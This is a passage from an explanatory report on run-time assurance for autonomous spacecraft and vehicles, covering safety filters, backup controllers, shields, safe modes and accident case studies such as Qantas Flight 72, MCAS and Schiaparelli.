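Combining the two ways of testing a state with the two ways of intervening gives four designs. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues, 2021) tests all four on one simulated task, in which a 12-kilogram spacecraft starts almost 10 kilometres from its target and must slow down as it approaches. Its speed limit is about 4.3 m/s at 1 kilometre and 0.24 m/s at 10 metres, and its speed along each axis must stay below 10 m/s. The primary controller is deliberately aggressive and ignores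 these limits.

| Testing a state | Intervening | Relative computing time | Behaviour near the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precomputed safe set | Switching | 1.00 | Held the spacecraft at the limit |
| Precomputed safe set | Filtering | 3.25 | Acted early and never touched the limit |
| Simulated backup manoeuvre | Switching | 11.31 | Flipped repeatedly between controllers |
| Simulated backup manoeuvre | Filtering | 13.33 | Looked the same as filtering with a precomputed set |

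All four designs kept the spacecraft safe. Dunlap and colleagues recommend a precomputed safe set wherever engineers can find one. They favour switching when computing power is scarce. For real operations they favour filtering, because filtering interferes less and handles several limits at once better.

The task suited precomputation unusually well because the thrusters were strong enough to keep speeds within the limits from every permitted state, so the safe set was identical to the set of permitted states. The simulated manoeuvres covered only five seconds. A machine that needs several minutes to reach safety would require a much longer simulation, which would probably widen the gap in computing time.

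### When nobody has verified the backup controller

The original Simplex architecture requires a backup controller that engineers have proved safe, and such a controller may be hard to build. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) remove this requirement in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. (CPS, or cyber-physical systems, are software-controlled machines.) Their design always keeps a list of commands it has already checked that would bring the machine to safety.

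Take the same vehicle, now 8 metres from the wall at 2 m/s, with each command lasting one second:

1. The primary controller asks for full thrust. The backup controller proposes a plan that begins with that command: thrust for one second, brake for three, then stay still.
2. The decision module simulates the plan. The vehicle stops 1 metre from the wall, so the module accepts the plan, sends the thrust command and stores the rest.
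3. The vehicle is now 5.5 metres away at 3 m/s, and the primary controller asks for full thrust again. That would leave it 2 metres away at 4 m/s, with 8 metres needed to stop. No plan that starts this way can succeed.
4. The module rejects the new plan and sends the next stored command, which is to brake. The rest of the old plan still stops the vehicle 1 metre from the wall.

Both controllers can be neural networks. Mehmood and colleagues proved that the machine stays safe whatever the controllers propose, provided that it starts with a safe plan and the decision module accepts only plans that stay safe forever. If the computer is too slow to finish checking a new plan in time, the module continues with the stored one.

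A module that rejected every new plan would meet this guarantee but be useless. A second theorem therefore gives conditions under which the primary controller keeps full control. Each of the primary controller's commands must leave the system a way to reach safety, the backup controller must find a safe plan whenever one exists, and the module must recognise every such plan as safe.

In one simulation, neural networks had to fly 15 F-16s across a circle at the same time. Two of the aircraft collided when the networks flew them directly. With the decision module in place, the aircraft stayed at least 1,500 feet (about 460 metres) apart, in a pattern resembling a roundabout. This is a convincing example of a check making imperfect networks safer, although the proof still relies on an accurate model of how the aircraft move.

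### Action masks and shields

Some controllers choose from a short list of actions instead of setting a continuous value such as thrust. A spacecraft planner, for example, might choose between taking a picture, charging the battery and sending data. An action mask removes unacceptable options before the controller chooses. If the controller is a neural network, the software sets the probability of each removed option to zero and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add to 1.

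Suppose the vehicle is 8 metres from the wall, moving towards it at 3 m/s, and can thrust, coast or brake for one second. The network gives these options probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. Thrusting would leave the vehicle 4.5 metres from the wall when it needs 8 metres to stop, so the mask removes that option. Coasting would leave it 5 metres away when it needs 4.5 metres to stop, so coasting is safe, as is braking. The network then coasts with a probability of two-thirds and brakes with a probability of one-third.

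A mask can follow a simple rule, such as never firing the thrusters while docked. A shield considers the longer-term consequences and permits only commands that leave some way of staying safe afterwards. It can screen the options in advance or correct the controller's choice. Engineers can compute a shield by treating the task as a game against the worst possible surroundings:

1. Start with every state that obeys the rules.
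2. Remove any state in which every command might lead to a state that is no longer in the set.
3. Repeat until there is nothing more to remove.

The remaining states form the safe set, and the shield allows only commands that are certain to keep the machine within it. Miller and colleagues note that calculating the safe set requires a model of the machine and can take a lot of computation. Six variables with 100 possible values each produce a trillion states to examine. They add that a controller trained with a shield also needs the shield in operation.

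Old sensor data make the choice harder. If the surroundings are fixed and the model is exact, the software can work out the present state from the last observation and the commands sent since. It can't do this with certainty when other objects are moving. Suppose the vehicle is following another one at 3 m/s, and both can brake at up to 1 m/s². A sensor reading from one second ago showed the leader moving at 2 m/s, at a point that is now 5 m ahead of the vehicle.

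A fresh reading might show that the leader has kept its speed and is now 7 metres ahead. It would need another 2 metres to stop, so it could stop no closer than 9 metres ahead. The follower could then safely coast for a second, because coasting and then braking takes 7.5 metres. Without that reading, the follower can't rule out that the leader started braking a second ago and is about to stop only 7 metres ahead. A shield designed for delayed observations permits only commands that are safe for every position the leader could now have, so it blocks coasting but allows braking, which takes 4.5 metres. As the data gets older, the shield has to cover more possibilities and permits fewer commands.

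### What the guarantees assume

Even when the software enforces a limit on every command, the limit can fail in practice if one of its assumptions is false. Each row of the table describes the vehicle near the wall with one assumption broken.

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The machine starts in the safe set | At 8 metres and 4.1 m/s, stopping takes 8.4 metres |
| Some available command satisfies every limit | The wall requires full braking, but a vehicle close behind makes full braking unsafe |
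| The model is accurate | Worn brakes deliver 90% of their rated force, so stopping from 4 m/s takes 8.9 metres |
| The check runs often enough | Holding the permitted acceleration of 1/6 for a full second leaves 4.92 metres, with 5.01 needed |
| The state estimate is good enough | The wall is 7 metres away instead of 8 |

All the designs need a reasonable model and state estimate, but they differ in their need for a backup controller. The Simplex architecture needs one that works from every state in its safe set. A filter with a precomputed set needs none in theory, but Hobbs and colleagues advise having one for when the optimisation finds no solution. The black-box variant can follow its stored plan when that happens.

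Limits can conflict in practice. In *Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, van Wijk and Hobbs (2023) simulated five spacecraft flying around another one, with limits on collisions, speed and pointing near the Sun. They ran 2,000 simulations from different starting positions. One central filter for all five spacecraft enforced every limit in every run, but the group succeeded in 90.95% of runs when each spacecraft had its own filter.

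All the failures involved a rule that no spacecraft should be where turning its sensor towards another would bring the Sun into view. Each filter assumed that its own spacecraft could accelerate away at full strength, which was not always possible when several spacecraft had conflicting limits. Without this rule, the separate filters also succeeded in every run. However, a central filter is hard to use with distant spacecraft because it needs the state and commands of all of them.

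McQuinn and colleagues handle conflicts between limits by ranking them. The optimisation may relax the less important limits, but they attach a very large penalty, for example a factor of 10¹², so that it does this only when no command satisfies every limit. At least one limit must stay fixed. This is a sensible way to keep the machine working, but a limit that the software may relax is a soft constraint.

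Limiting fuel use creates a different conflict, because the filter might then be unable to fire the thrusters to prevent a collision. Dunlap and colleagues therefore left the fuel limit out of their filter for the inspection task. Instead, before the fuel allowance runs out, a latched switch sends the spacecraft into an orbit around its target that requires no fuel.

The assumption that the state estimate is accurate is the hardest to protect, because the check cannot correct an error it cannot detect. Designers can add monitors that reject impossible readings or notice when a sensor has stopped sending data. If a monitor finds a fault on an aircraft with a pilot, the protection can switch itself off. An unsupervised machine would then be left with only its primary controller, so it needs a fallback that does not depend on the failed sensor.

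### Can a spacecraft's computer keep up?

Computers built to withstand radiation are usually slower than ordinary ones, and may be too slow to solve an optimisation problem several times a second. Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) measured computation times for a spacecraft inspection task in *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance Control Policies*. They estimated that the control system would need to run no more than ten times a second, which allows at least 100 milliseconds per decision. The table gives their results for a radiation-tolerant processor.

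| Software | Typical time | Slowest run |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 0.025 ms | 0.16 ms |
| Filter with a precomputed safe set | 0.12 ms | 0.42 ms |
| Filter with a simulated backup manoeuvre, 2 points | 0.5 ms | 0.8 ms |
| Filter with a simulated backup manoeuvre, 20 points | 5.5 ms | 9.2 ms |
| Discrete-time filter | 4 to 15 ms | 60 seconds, when the test stopped it |

The discrete-time filter limits how far the measure of safety can fall between checks, so it suits machines that cannot check often. Its equations are usually nonlinear, and the general-purpose solver sometimes failed to finish. At 3 m/s, the vehicle in the wall example would cover 8 metres in under three seconds. Dunlap and colleagues think a better-tuned solver could be much faster, but recommend the filter with a precomputed safe set.

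They conclude that every design except the discrete-time filter was fast enough. This is broadly right, but a typical run time doesn't guarantee that every run will be fast enough. On one of the three commercial boards they also tested, the filter with a precomputed safe set typically took 4.4 milliseconds, but the slowest of 1,000 runs took 148. A designer would have to decide in advance which command the machine should carry out while it waits for the filter.

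The results are also less reassuring for deep space than for orbits near Earth. According to the same paper, radiation-tolerant processors suit medium-length missions in low orbits or short missions in high orbits. Long missions need radiation-hardened processors, which the tests did not include.

### Do hard limits make a machine too cautious?

A limit that intervenes too often would make a controller safe but almost useless. The wall example suggests that a good limit interferes little with normal operation. At 8 metres and 2 m/s, the filter still allows full thrust. It restricts the controller mainly near the edge of the safe region, and much of that restriction comes from the designers' uncertainty. A possible position error of 1 metre lowers the top speed by about 6%, so a better position sensor would help more than a looser limit.

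A weak backup controller makes the switch restrict the primary controller more. If the backup brakes at only half strength, the switch has to intervene at 2.8 m/s instead of 4 m/s, even though the vehicle could stop from the higher speed. Miller and colleagues give a small example in which the primary controller can visit a state and return safely, but the backup controller would crash from there. A switch whose guarantee depends on the backup controller has to rule out that state and the safe route through it.

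Their remedy is to train the switch. It earns a reward whenever it leaves the primary controller in charge, and a penalty for any violation. To make the penalty large enough, they use this formula:

penalty = r / (γⁿ(1 − γ))

Here r is the largest reward for one step, γ is the discount factor and n is the maximum number of steps. No run can collect more than r/(1 − γ) in discounted reward, and dividing by γⁿ keeps the penalty at least that large after discounting, even for a violation at the last step. With γ = 0.995 and 400 steps, the values used in most tests, the penalty is about 1,500 points, compared with a reward of 1 point for each step under the primary controller. The cautious choice in this design is to use the backup controller, which still flies the aircraft or drives the car, whereas a penalty this heavy might teach another robot to do nothing.

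In simulations of vehicles following a leader, the trained switch had no safety violations and often used the primary controller over 50% more than the usual methods did. The comparison is limited because most of the other switches looked ahead for broken rules, a shortcut that sometimes let the vehicles crash. In two of the more complex settings, one of those switches also used the primary controller more than the trained switch did.

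These results make a good case that many existing limits are stricter than necessary, but they give weaker support for using a trained switch on a machine that nobody can rescue. The proof covers the best possible switching policy, and training may find a worse one, so the evidence that the trained switch is safe again comes from tests. Stronger brakes, a better backup manoeuvre or a more accurate sensor would also give the primary controller more freedom, without making the last check depend on training.

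## What should a machine do when it cannot safely go on?

A vehicle that has braked short of a wall is safe for the moment. But if its distance sensor has failed, it cannot drive on, and it needs a fallback that lasts until someone finds the fault.

A fallback is acceptable if the machine can reach it from wherever trouble starts, using only equipment that still works, and can stay there until help arrives. NASA's *Fault Protection* (1995), which records the practice of the agency's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), gives two weeks as the typical wait. Engineers leave a fault to operators, instead of building in an onboard response, if it can go two weeks without attention and operators are able to deal with it.

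Some faults need a response within an hour. Morgan (2011), in *Resolving the Difficulties Encountered by JPL Interplanetary Robotic Spacecraft in Flight*, gives an example from Cassini, which orbited Saturn. If a valve failed to close after the spacecraft had pressurised its fuel tanks, the pressure could reach a catastrophic level before the first warning arrived on Earth.

| Fallback | Example | What it needs | What ends the wait |
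|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping | A rover on level ground | Working brakes | The battery runs down |
| Loitering | A drone flying in circles | A working engine and steering | The fuel runs out |
| Retreating | A spacecraft backing away from an asteroid | Working thrusters and a clear path | Depends on where it retreats to |
| Drifting | A spacecraft coasting past a space station | A suitable orbit, chosen beforehand | Small forces bend the path |

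Stopping can protect a rover but destroy a drone in flight, so the fallback has to suit the machine. Designers also have to consider what will probably have broken by the time the fallback starts, since retreating is little use after a thruster failure.

### Safe mode, step by step

Most JPL spacecraft share a general-purpose safe mode. Morgan, in *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft*, describes how it works:

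1. Software monitors compare measurements, such as voltages and temperatures, with preset limits. A monitor may wait for several bad readings in a row. If each reading has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of three wrong ones in a row is one in a million, but waiting for them takes time.
2. The spacecraft cancels its current list of commands and sheds load, which means switching off everything it can do without, including its science instruments.
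3. It turns to an attitude that keeps its temperatures safe. A solar-powered spacecraft also turns its panels towards the Sun.
4. It switches to a low-gain antenna, whose wide beam needs less precise aiming but carries data slowly.
5. It holds this state while the operators look for the cause.

The goals of keeping a spacecraft's hardware safe, receiving commands and sending data can conflict. NASA ranks them in that order. Operators may be able to repair a silent spacecraft if it still receives commands, but not one that can only transmit.

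A severe power failure could shut down the main computer before it ran any of these steps, so the power system needs its own response. Cassini carried three generators that ran on radioactive decay. If one short-circuited and the voltage stayed low for long enough, the power system would isolate all three, disconnect nonessential equipment and restore power to the rest. Once the computer was running again, its software would reconnect the working generators and start safe mode.

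JPL designed these responses mainly for broken hardware. According to NASA's guidance, they don't have to cover design errors or operators' mistakes, though they give some protection against both. But a learned controller could set a spacecraft tumbling while every component worked. Safe mode would help only if a monitor detected the tumbling and separate software then took over the pointing.

### When no command arrives

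Safe mode is of little use if the operators' commands cannot get through. A command-loss timer covers this case. Cassini's timer counted down from a preset value, usually several days, and started again whenever a command arrived. If it reached zero, the software treated the spacecraft's receiving equipment as faulty, even though the real problem might be an antenna on Earth. According to Morgan, it then worked through a list:

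1. Enter safe mode, point the large antenna at the Sun and wait 15 hours. From Saturn, Earth is never more than about 6 degrees from the Sun, so this also points the antenna roughly at Earth.
2. Swap part of the radio system for its spare and wait five to seven hours.
3. Continue through the other radio units and antennas, waiting after each group of changes.
4. Swap the main computer for its spare and start the list again.

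The waits gave operators time to try each new arrangement. A signal took about three hours to make the round trip, so if the waits had been one hour, the controller would have changed the equipment again before the operators' command could arrive.

JPL normally makes a fault response stop after its last step, so that a false alarm cannot make it repeat forever. The exception is the command-loss response, which repeats until a command arrives, because the spacecraft might otherwise stay out of contact for good. The response then stops and leaves the equipment in the arrangement that worked.

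A scheduled automatic reset can also undo a human mistake. In July 2023, operators sent Voyager 2 commands that accidentally pointed its antenna 2 degrees away from Earth. NASA said the spacecraft was due to reset its orientation on its own in mid-October. In the meantime, the agency planned to try a more powerful transmission. Voyager 2 could wait twelve weeks because it was coasting and had no deadline.

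### How often do spacecraft enter safe mode?

*A Statistical Analysis and Predictive Modeling of Safing Events for Interplanetary Spacecraft* (Pujari, 2018) analysed 240 safe-mode events on 21 spacecraft, starting with Galileo, which launched in 1989. Two fitted curves put the chance of another event within 400 days at 78% and 80%, and the chance of recovering within 72 hours at 71.5% and 74.5%.

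The parameters listed for the more detailed curve imply a lower chance of recovering within 72 hours, about 65%, and that about 3% of outages last longer than two weeks. An outage ends only when normal work resumes, so a long one may be due to a difficult repair rather than operators being out of contact.

People account for much of the delay. Pujari, Imken and Lightsey (2019), in *Exploration of Safing Event Models for Interplanetary Spacecraft*, count everything from the fault to the return to work, including the wait for the next scheduled contact, the investigation, the correction and the signal's travel time. At Mars, the signal's round trip is at most about 1% of 72 hours. Travel time matters far more for Voyager 1, whose signals take 23 hours each way. After a command to switch on a heater unexpectedly triggered its fault protection, two days passed before engineers looked for its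 reply and found no signal, according to Live Science's *Voyager 1 loses contact with NASA*.

Both analyses assume that one event does not lead to another, which can make the risk look too low. SatNews (2025) reported that Juno entered safe mode twice during a single flyby of Jupiter in April 2025. Its instruments stayed off for the rest of the flyby.

Safe mode also switches off the thrusters. This rarely matters for a coasting spacecraft, but an electric engine is so weak that it may have to run for months. *Initial Guess Generation for Low-Thrust Trajectory Design with Robustness to Missed-Thrust-Events* (2025) studies a route with about 276 days of continuous thrust. Pujari's more detailed curve gives roughly a two-in-three chance of at least one safe-mode event in a period that long.

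A spacecraft that misses enough thrust can lose the whole mission, depending on how much time and fuel remain, according to *Statistical Analysis of the Role of Invariant Manifolds on Robust Trajectories* (2024). Planners can choose a route that tolerates interruptions. The 2025 paper simulates outages of up to 1.5 days, but only about 40% of recorded outages are that short.

### New Horizons, ten days before Pluto

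On 4 July 2015, two demanding tasks running at once overloaded the main computer on New Horizons, according to Lakdawalla's *New Horizons "back in action" after safe mode event* (2015). The onboard autopilot switched to the backup computer, put the spacecraft in safe mode and ordered the backup to contact Earth. Operators lost the signal at 1:54 p.m. US Eastern time and regained it at 3:15 p.m., according to NASA's *New Horizons Team Responds to Spacecraft Anomaly*.

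The signal took about 4.5 hours to reach Earth, so the spacecraft had stopped transmitting at around 9:25 a.m. and resumed by about 10:45. Its fallback had restored the radio link about three hours before anyone on Earth could have noticed a problem.

The rest of the recovery depended on people. A review board met at 4 p.m., and each exchange with the spacecraft took nine hours. Lakdawalla reported that science stopped for four days. NASA said the lost observations did not affect any of the mission's primary objectives. The team planned to resume science on 7 July, just in time for the main encounter commands.

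### Orbits that miss the target

Drifting is an attractive fallback near another spacecraft because it needs no working engine. An approach is passively safe when the spacecraft would miss its target even if its engine failed. Designers have to choose such a path beforehand, since the spacecraft can't correct its course after the failure.

Suppose the target is in a circular orbit. Let x be the spacecraft's height above it, y the distance ahead of it along the orbit and z the distance to one side. With the engine off, the Clohessy–Wiltshire equations, a standard approximation for nearby spacecraft, give the motion:

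x″ = 3n²x + 2ny′

y″ = −2nx′

z″ = −n²z

One prime mark means speed and two mean acceleration, while n is 2π divided by the time the target takes to complete an orbit. After one orbit, the distance ahead has changed by

drift = −6π(2x + y′/n)

where x and y′ are the values when the engine stopped.

Stopping is therefore a poor fallback here. If the orbit takes 90 minutes and the spacecraft comes to rest 100 metres above its target, it will be about 3.8 kilometres further back one orbit later. The drift disappears only if

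y′ = −2nx

At 100 metres, this means moving backwards at 23 centimetres per second. The spacecraft then follows a closed ellipse relative to the target, twice as long as it is high. The spacecraft also needs x′ = ny/2 for the target to be at the ellipse's centre.

If the backward speed is wrong by even 1 centimetre per second, the ellipse no longer closes. It shifts about 160 metres along the orbit with each revolution and could eventually carry the spacecraft into the target.

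Sideways motion protects against this. Designers can time it so that the spacecraft is farthest to the side when it is level with the target, and directly over or under the target's line of flight only when it is well above or below. Seen from behind, the path forms a ring around the target. If the spacecraft drifts, the ring becomes a corkscrew that passes around the target. With a ring 100 metres in radius, the same speed error would still leave at least 65 metres between the spacecraft and the target's line of flight.

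The fuel-free orbit that Dunlap and colleagues used in their inspection simulations is a fallback of this kind. Its equations leave out air drag, which slows two differently shaped vehicles by different amounts, so designers must also decide how long the orbit has to keep the vehicles from colliding. For docking, they must eventually give up passive safety because the two vehicles have to touch.

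### A separate unit for backing away

Europe's Automated Transfer Vehicle (ATV) was a 20.7-tonne cargo ship that automatically docked with the International Space Station. Its main flight computer consisted of three identical machines that monitored one another. If the approach went wrong, monitoring software could first move the vehicle to a parking orbit, according to ESA's *ATV technology for managing malfunctions*. But that software shared some hardware with the main system, so a single fault might affect both.

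The European Space Agency (ESA) therefore added a Monitoring and Safing Unit with its own sensors, batteries and thrusters. It shared only propellant with the rest of the vehicle. The unit had two computers, one in charge and one ready to replace it. ESA's *New state of the art software will safeguard ATV rendezvous* (2006) explains what it did:

1. It continuously compared the ATV's position and the main computer's performance with stored data.
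2. If it detected a critical failure or an unsafe approach, it cut off the main control system.
3. It fired its own thrusters to put the ATV on a safe path away from the station.
4. It turned the vehicle towards the Sun to keep the batteries charged.

The station's crew and the control centre in Toulouse could also trigger the manoeuvre.

The unit did not have to dock the vehicle, so its software could be simple. The software had 15,000 lines of code, compared with about a million on the whole ATV. ESA kept it small so that engineers could test all of it. A separate company checked the developer's work, and testers tried to make selected parts fail.

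In March 2008, the first ATV, Jules Verne, demonstrated the manoeuvre in flight before it docked. Controllers received confirmation less than two hours after the test began, according to ESA's *Jules Verne demonstrates flawless Collision Avoidance Manoeuvre* (2008). The test was strong evidence that the vehicle could retreat, but because it was planned, it was weaker evidence that the unit would have recognised a real emergency in time.

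### Retreating from an asteroid

NASA's OSIRIS-REx, which collected a sample from the asteroid Bennu in 2020, received its abort rule after launch. *OSIRIS-REx Operational Key Decision Points* (Burns and Lauretta, 2025) explains that the team had expected broad areas of fine material and designed the spacecraft to land its sampling arm within 25 metres of a chosen point. But Bennu was covered in boulders, and its largest hazard-free areas were only 4 metres in radius, so the team updated the software.

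Engineers drew a hazard map for each candidate site because the spacecraft might tip by up to 25 degrees on contact and then hit a boulder as it backed away. The software used the map to abort wherever they had estimated the chance of damage at more than 0.5%.

During OSIRIS-REx's descent, the software matched camera images to known surface features to estimate the spacecraft's position and speed. The mission's *TAG Technical Poster* (2020) places the final decision 5 metres above the surface, about a minute before contact. The software predicted where the spacecraft would touch the surface, compared that point with the map and either continued the descent or fired the thrusters to retreat.

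The abort rule also influenced the choice of site. The team estimated that an abort was just under 8% likely at Nightingale, roughly ten times as likely as at Osprey. But Nightingale had more material small enough to collect. The advisers were split, and the mission's leaders chose Nightingale. They could accept a higher chance of an abort because the spacecraft was designed for up to three attempts. *Contact with Bennu! Flight Performance Versus Prediction of OSIRIS-REx TAG Sample Collection* (2022) reports that the spacecraft arrived within 1 metre of its target and collected a sample on the first try.

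Retreat suited Bennu because its gravity is weak and the space behind the spacecraft was empty. But the abort decision relied on the same position estimate as the descent, so if that estimate had been 5 metres out, the software would have checked the wrong point on the map. The ATV's safety unit had separate sensors, which protected it better against this kind of error.

### When waiting means loss

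A spacecraft arriving at a planet has to fire its engine at the right time to enter orbit. If it goes into safe mode instead, it may fly past the planet. NASA's guidance therefore reverses the usual priorities during such critical events, so the fault-protection system must put completing the event ahead of the spacecraft's safety.

Designers can disable monitors whose false alarms might interrupt the engine burn, but a disabled monitor will also miss a real fault. If a fault response can run without disturbing the burn, the two continue together. Otherwise, as Morgan explains, the critical commands pause until the response finishes and then resume automatically. Continuing the burn makes sense because stopping would certainly lose the chance to reach orbit, while a spacecraft with a minor fault might still get there.

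Landing on a planet with an atmosphere is harder still, because a falling lander cannot stop until it reaches the surface. It can switch to spare equipment or steer towards smoother ground on the way down, but it can postpone the landing only while it can still stay in orbit. A lander that flies directly from Earth into the atmosphere may never have that choice.

Underwater vehicles usually have an easy fallback, which is to drop a weight, float to the surface and radio their position. But a vehicle that floats up under an ice shelf gets pressed against the ice, still out of radio contact. It could switch on an acoustic beacon, but hundreds of metres of ice may separate it from a recovery team. A better fallback is to return to open water, so the vehicle must always keep enough energy for the journey.

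A vehicle that turns back with half its battery left may not reach open water. Suppose it can run for seven hours at 1.5 metres per second through the water, and a current of 0.3 metres per second helps it on the way in, so that it travels at 1.8 metres per second going in but only 1.2 coming out. If it turns back after 3.5 hours, its battery will run out about 7.6 kilometres short of open water. It has to turn back within 2.8 hours, with at least 60% of its battery left, and sooner if the current might strengthen.

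The return journey also depends on navigation. A vehicle that loses its position estimate cannot follow a planned route, but it might be able to steer a fixed compass heading. This works only if planners choose a survey area where the same heading leads to open water from every point.

### Abandoning the task or finishing it

After a fault, a fail-safe design stops its task but leaves the machine in a safe state, while a fail-operational design keeps working. Ordinary spacecraft safe mode is fail-safe, but orbit insertion and landing need fail-operational equipment.

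A machine can be designed to keep working through some failures and to abandon its task safely when it cannot continue. ESA designed the Automated Transfer Vehicle (ATV) to complete its mission despite two independent failures, according to *Safety and autonomy make the ATV unique* (2005). If its responses to those failures were not enough, the safety unit would abandon the docking and protect the station.

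Continuing after a fault usually requires spare hardware and a reliable way to switch to it, but the switch can be the weak point. According to NASA's guidance, JPL had seen numerous supposedly redundant systems fail to transfer to their backups.

A backup controller need not perform as well as the one it replaces. A learned controller might land a spacecraft precisely and use little fuel, while a simpler, hand-written backup might keep it upright and slow its fall. The backup might miss the chosen site by a kilometre, which is acceptable if the surrounding ground is safe. If that ground is full of boulders, the backup is inadequate.

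The choice is easier for attitude control. Hobbs and colleagues note that early experiments with AI on spacecraft have focused on it, probably because it is simpler to train and safer to test. Pointing the wrong way can threaten power and communication, but those risks are easier to manage than the risks of moving to the wrong place. A conventional controller can often take over and turn the spacecraft back. Hobbs and colleagues also propose a "watchdog" that monitors the neural network's internal activity for signs of declining performance. Combined with run-time assurance, it could prompt a switch before the controller reached a hard limit.

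### Who ends the fallback?

Under NASA's guidance, a spacecraft should not automatically restart ordinary commands that a fault response has cancelled. Operators diagnose the problem and restore normal work. Onboard software may recognise a symptom without identifying its cause, so repeating the same commands could bring the fault back. If New Horizons had immediately run the same two tasks together again, it might have overloaded the backup computer too.

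Automatic return is reasonable when the machine can measure whether the danger has passed, or when it has no time to ask.

| Situation | Return to normal | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A safety filter slows a vehicle near a wall | Automatic | Sensors show when the vehicle can move freely again |
| A spacecraft enters safe mode while coasting | Ground command | The cause may be unknown, and the spacecraft can wait |
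| A fault interrupts orbit insertion | Automatic, after the fault response | Waiting would lose the opportunity |

The case for more automatic recovery is good, particularly on spacecraft with electric engines. If human response takes up much of a three-day outage, software that could handle familiar faults would save a lot of thrusting time. But the software could misdiagnose a fault and restart repeatedly. Designers can limit this risk by allowing automatic recovery only from listed causes and only a set number of times, after which the spacecraft stays in safe mode until operators intervene.

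For a learned controller, the rule for returning control needs to be stricter. If a backup controller takes over because of a bad command and then returns control in the same situation, a network whose weights have not changed will issue the bad command again. The backup should return control only after the situation has changed or the operators have corrected the network.

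## How have built-in limits and fallbacks failed?

Safety filters, backup controllers and safe modes all apply rules chosen in advance to an estimate of the system's state. In seven well-documented cases between 1994 and 2023, either the estimate or the rule was wrong. These were conventional programs with hand-written rules, and investigators could usually trace a failure to a particular threshold, a missing command or a gap in the logic.

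### Flight envelope protection

An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, angles and loads within which it can fly safely. One limit is the stall. A wing's lift increases with its angle of attack (the angle at which it meets the oncoming air) up to a certain point, then falls. On fly-by-wire aircraft, computers translate the pilot's inputs into movements of the control surfaces, so they can also block commands that would cause a stall. If the measured angle of attack is too high, the software lowers the nose, whatever the pilot is doing with the stick. Flight envelope protection is a kind of run-time assurance in which the primary controller is a pilot or an autopilot.

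The Airbus A330 has two functions that can lower the nose at a high angle of attack. One prevents stalls, and the other offsets a tendency to pitch up at high speed. Both move the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail that tip the nose up or down. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report on an accident involving these functions, gives their limits at the time as about 4 and 6 degrees of elevator movement. If both act at once, the movements add together.

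### Two false readings on Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an A330 with 303 passengers and 12 crew was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet (about 11,300 metres). One of its three air data units, which supply readings such as speed and angle of attack, began sending brief false values that it labelled as valid.

The flight computers had a rule for handling such errors:

1. Normally, use the average of angle-of-attack sensors 1 and 2.
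2. If either one strays too far from the median (the middle of all three readings), ignore both and use the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
3. If a reading stays wrong for more than a second, reject that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
4. When the 1.2 seconds are over, accept the next average of sensors 1 and 2 without comparing it with sensor 3.

The last step failed when one false reading shorter than a second started the 1.2-second wait and another was present when the wait ended. In the manufacturer's reconstruction, sensor 1 read 50.6 degrees and sensor 2 read 2.3 degrees, so the computers used an average of about 26 degrees. In response, the two protective functions together commanded about 10 degrees of nose-down elevator.

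The aircraft pitched to 8.4 degrees nose-down, and for about two seconds the captain's stick had no effect. Almost everyone not wearing a seat belt hit the ceiling. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously. A milder pitch-down followed less than three minutes later.

A larger error might have done less harm, because the computers switch off the stall protection if the angle they are using exceeds 30 degrees. That would have happened if sensor 1 had read 58 degrees instead of 50.6.

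The rule worked in most circumstances. It filtered out almost all the false readings on that flight, and the ATSB knew of no other such pitch-down in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. Airbus introduced the fault before the aircraft entered service, when it redesigned the logic to fix a problem found in flight tests. Neither the safety assessment nor the later tests detected the new fault.

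### MCAS and the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and farther forward. According to the US aviation regulator (FAA, 2020), they made the control column feel lighter than regulations allow near a stall and in hard manoeuvres. To correct this, Boeing added the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle of attack was high, the flaps were up and a pilot was flying by hand, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. MCAS was meant to give the controls the right feel, so it was not strictly envelope protection, but a false reading could trigger it just as it could trigger envelope protection.

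MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. If that sensor was stuck at a high value, two other features made the error much worse. Pilots could reverse the stabiliser's movement with a switch, but releasing the switch reset MCAS, which pushed the nose down again five seconds later. Each push also moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount from its current position, so several pushes could add up until the pilots could no longer raise the nose by pulling on the column.

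Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157. A repair shop had miscalibrated the replacement sensor on the Lion Air aircraft.

Boeing had considered a false activation and rated it "major", a category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". According to the Indonesian investigators' *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (KNKT, 2019), Boeing expected pilots to notice the moving trim wheel or the heavier column, and its simulator sessions indicated that they could recover with the column alone. But those sessions did not cover repeated false activations, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*.

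Boeing had also followed official guidance that pilots would respond within three seconds, but the crews took about eight, according to South China Morning Post's *Indonesia's Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX*. The same article describes a December 2018 simulator test in which two uncorrected MCAS activations made the control column too heavy to move. The pilots were in effect the fallback for MCAS, and Boeing had overestimated in its safety case how quickly they would understand what was happening.

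### Two landers that misjudged their altitude

Schiaparelli was a European test lander that reached Mars on 19 October 2016. The inquiry report by ESA's inspector general, Tolker-Nielsen (2017), in *EXOMARS 2016*, gives the sequence:

1. The parachute opened at about twice the speed of sound, and the lander swung faster than its rotation sensor could measure. The sensor set a flag to signal this.
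2. While the flag was set, the software assumed that the lander was turning steadily at the sensor's maximum rate. It was really swinging back and forth. The attitude estimate ended up wrong by about 165 degrees, which is nearly upside down.
3. The radar measured the distance to the ground correctly. To get the altitude, the software multiplied this distance by the cosine of the lander's estimated tilt. The cosine of 165 degrees is −0.97, so a distance of 3.7 kilometres would become an altitude of −3.6 kilometres.
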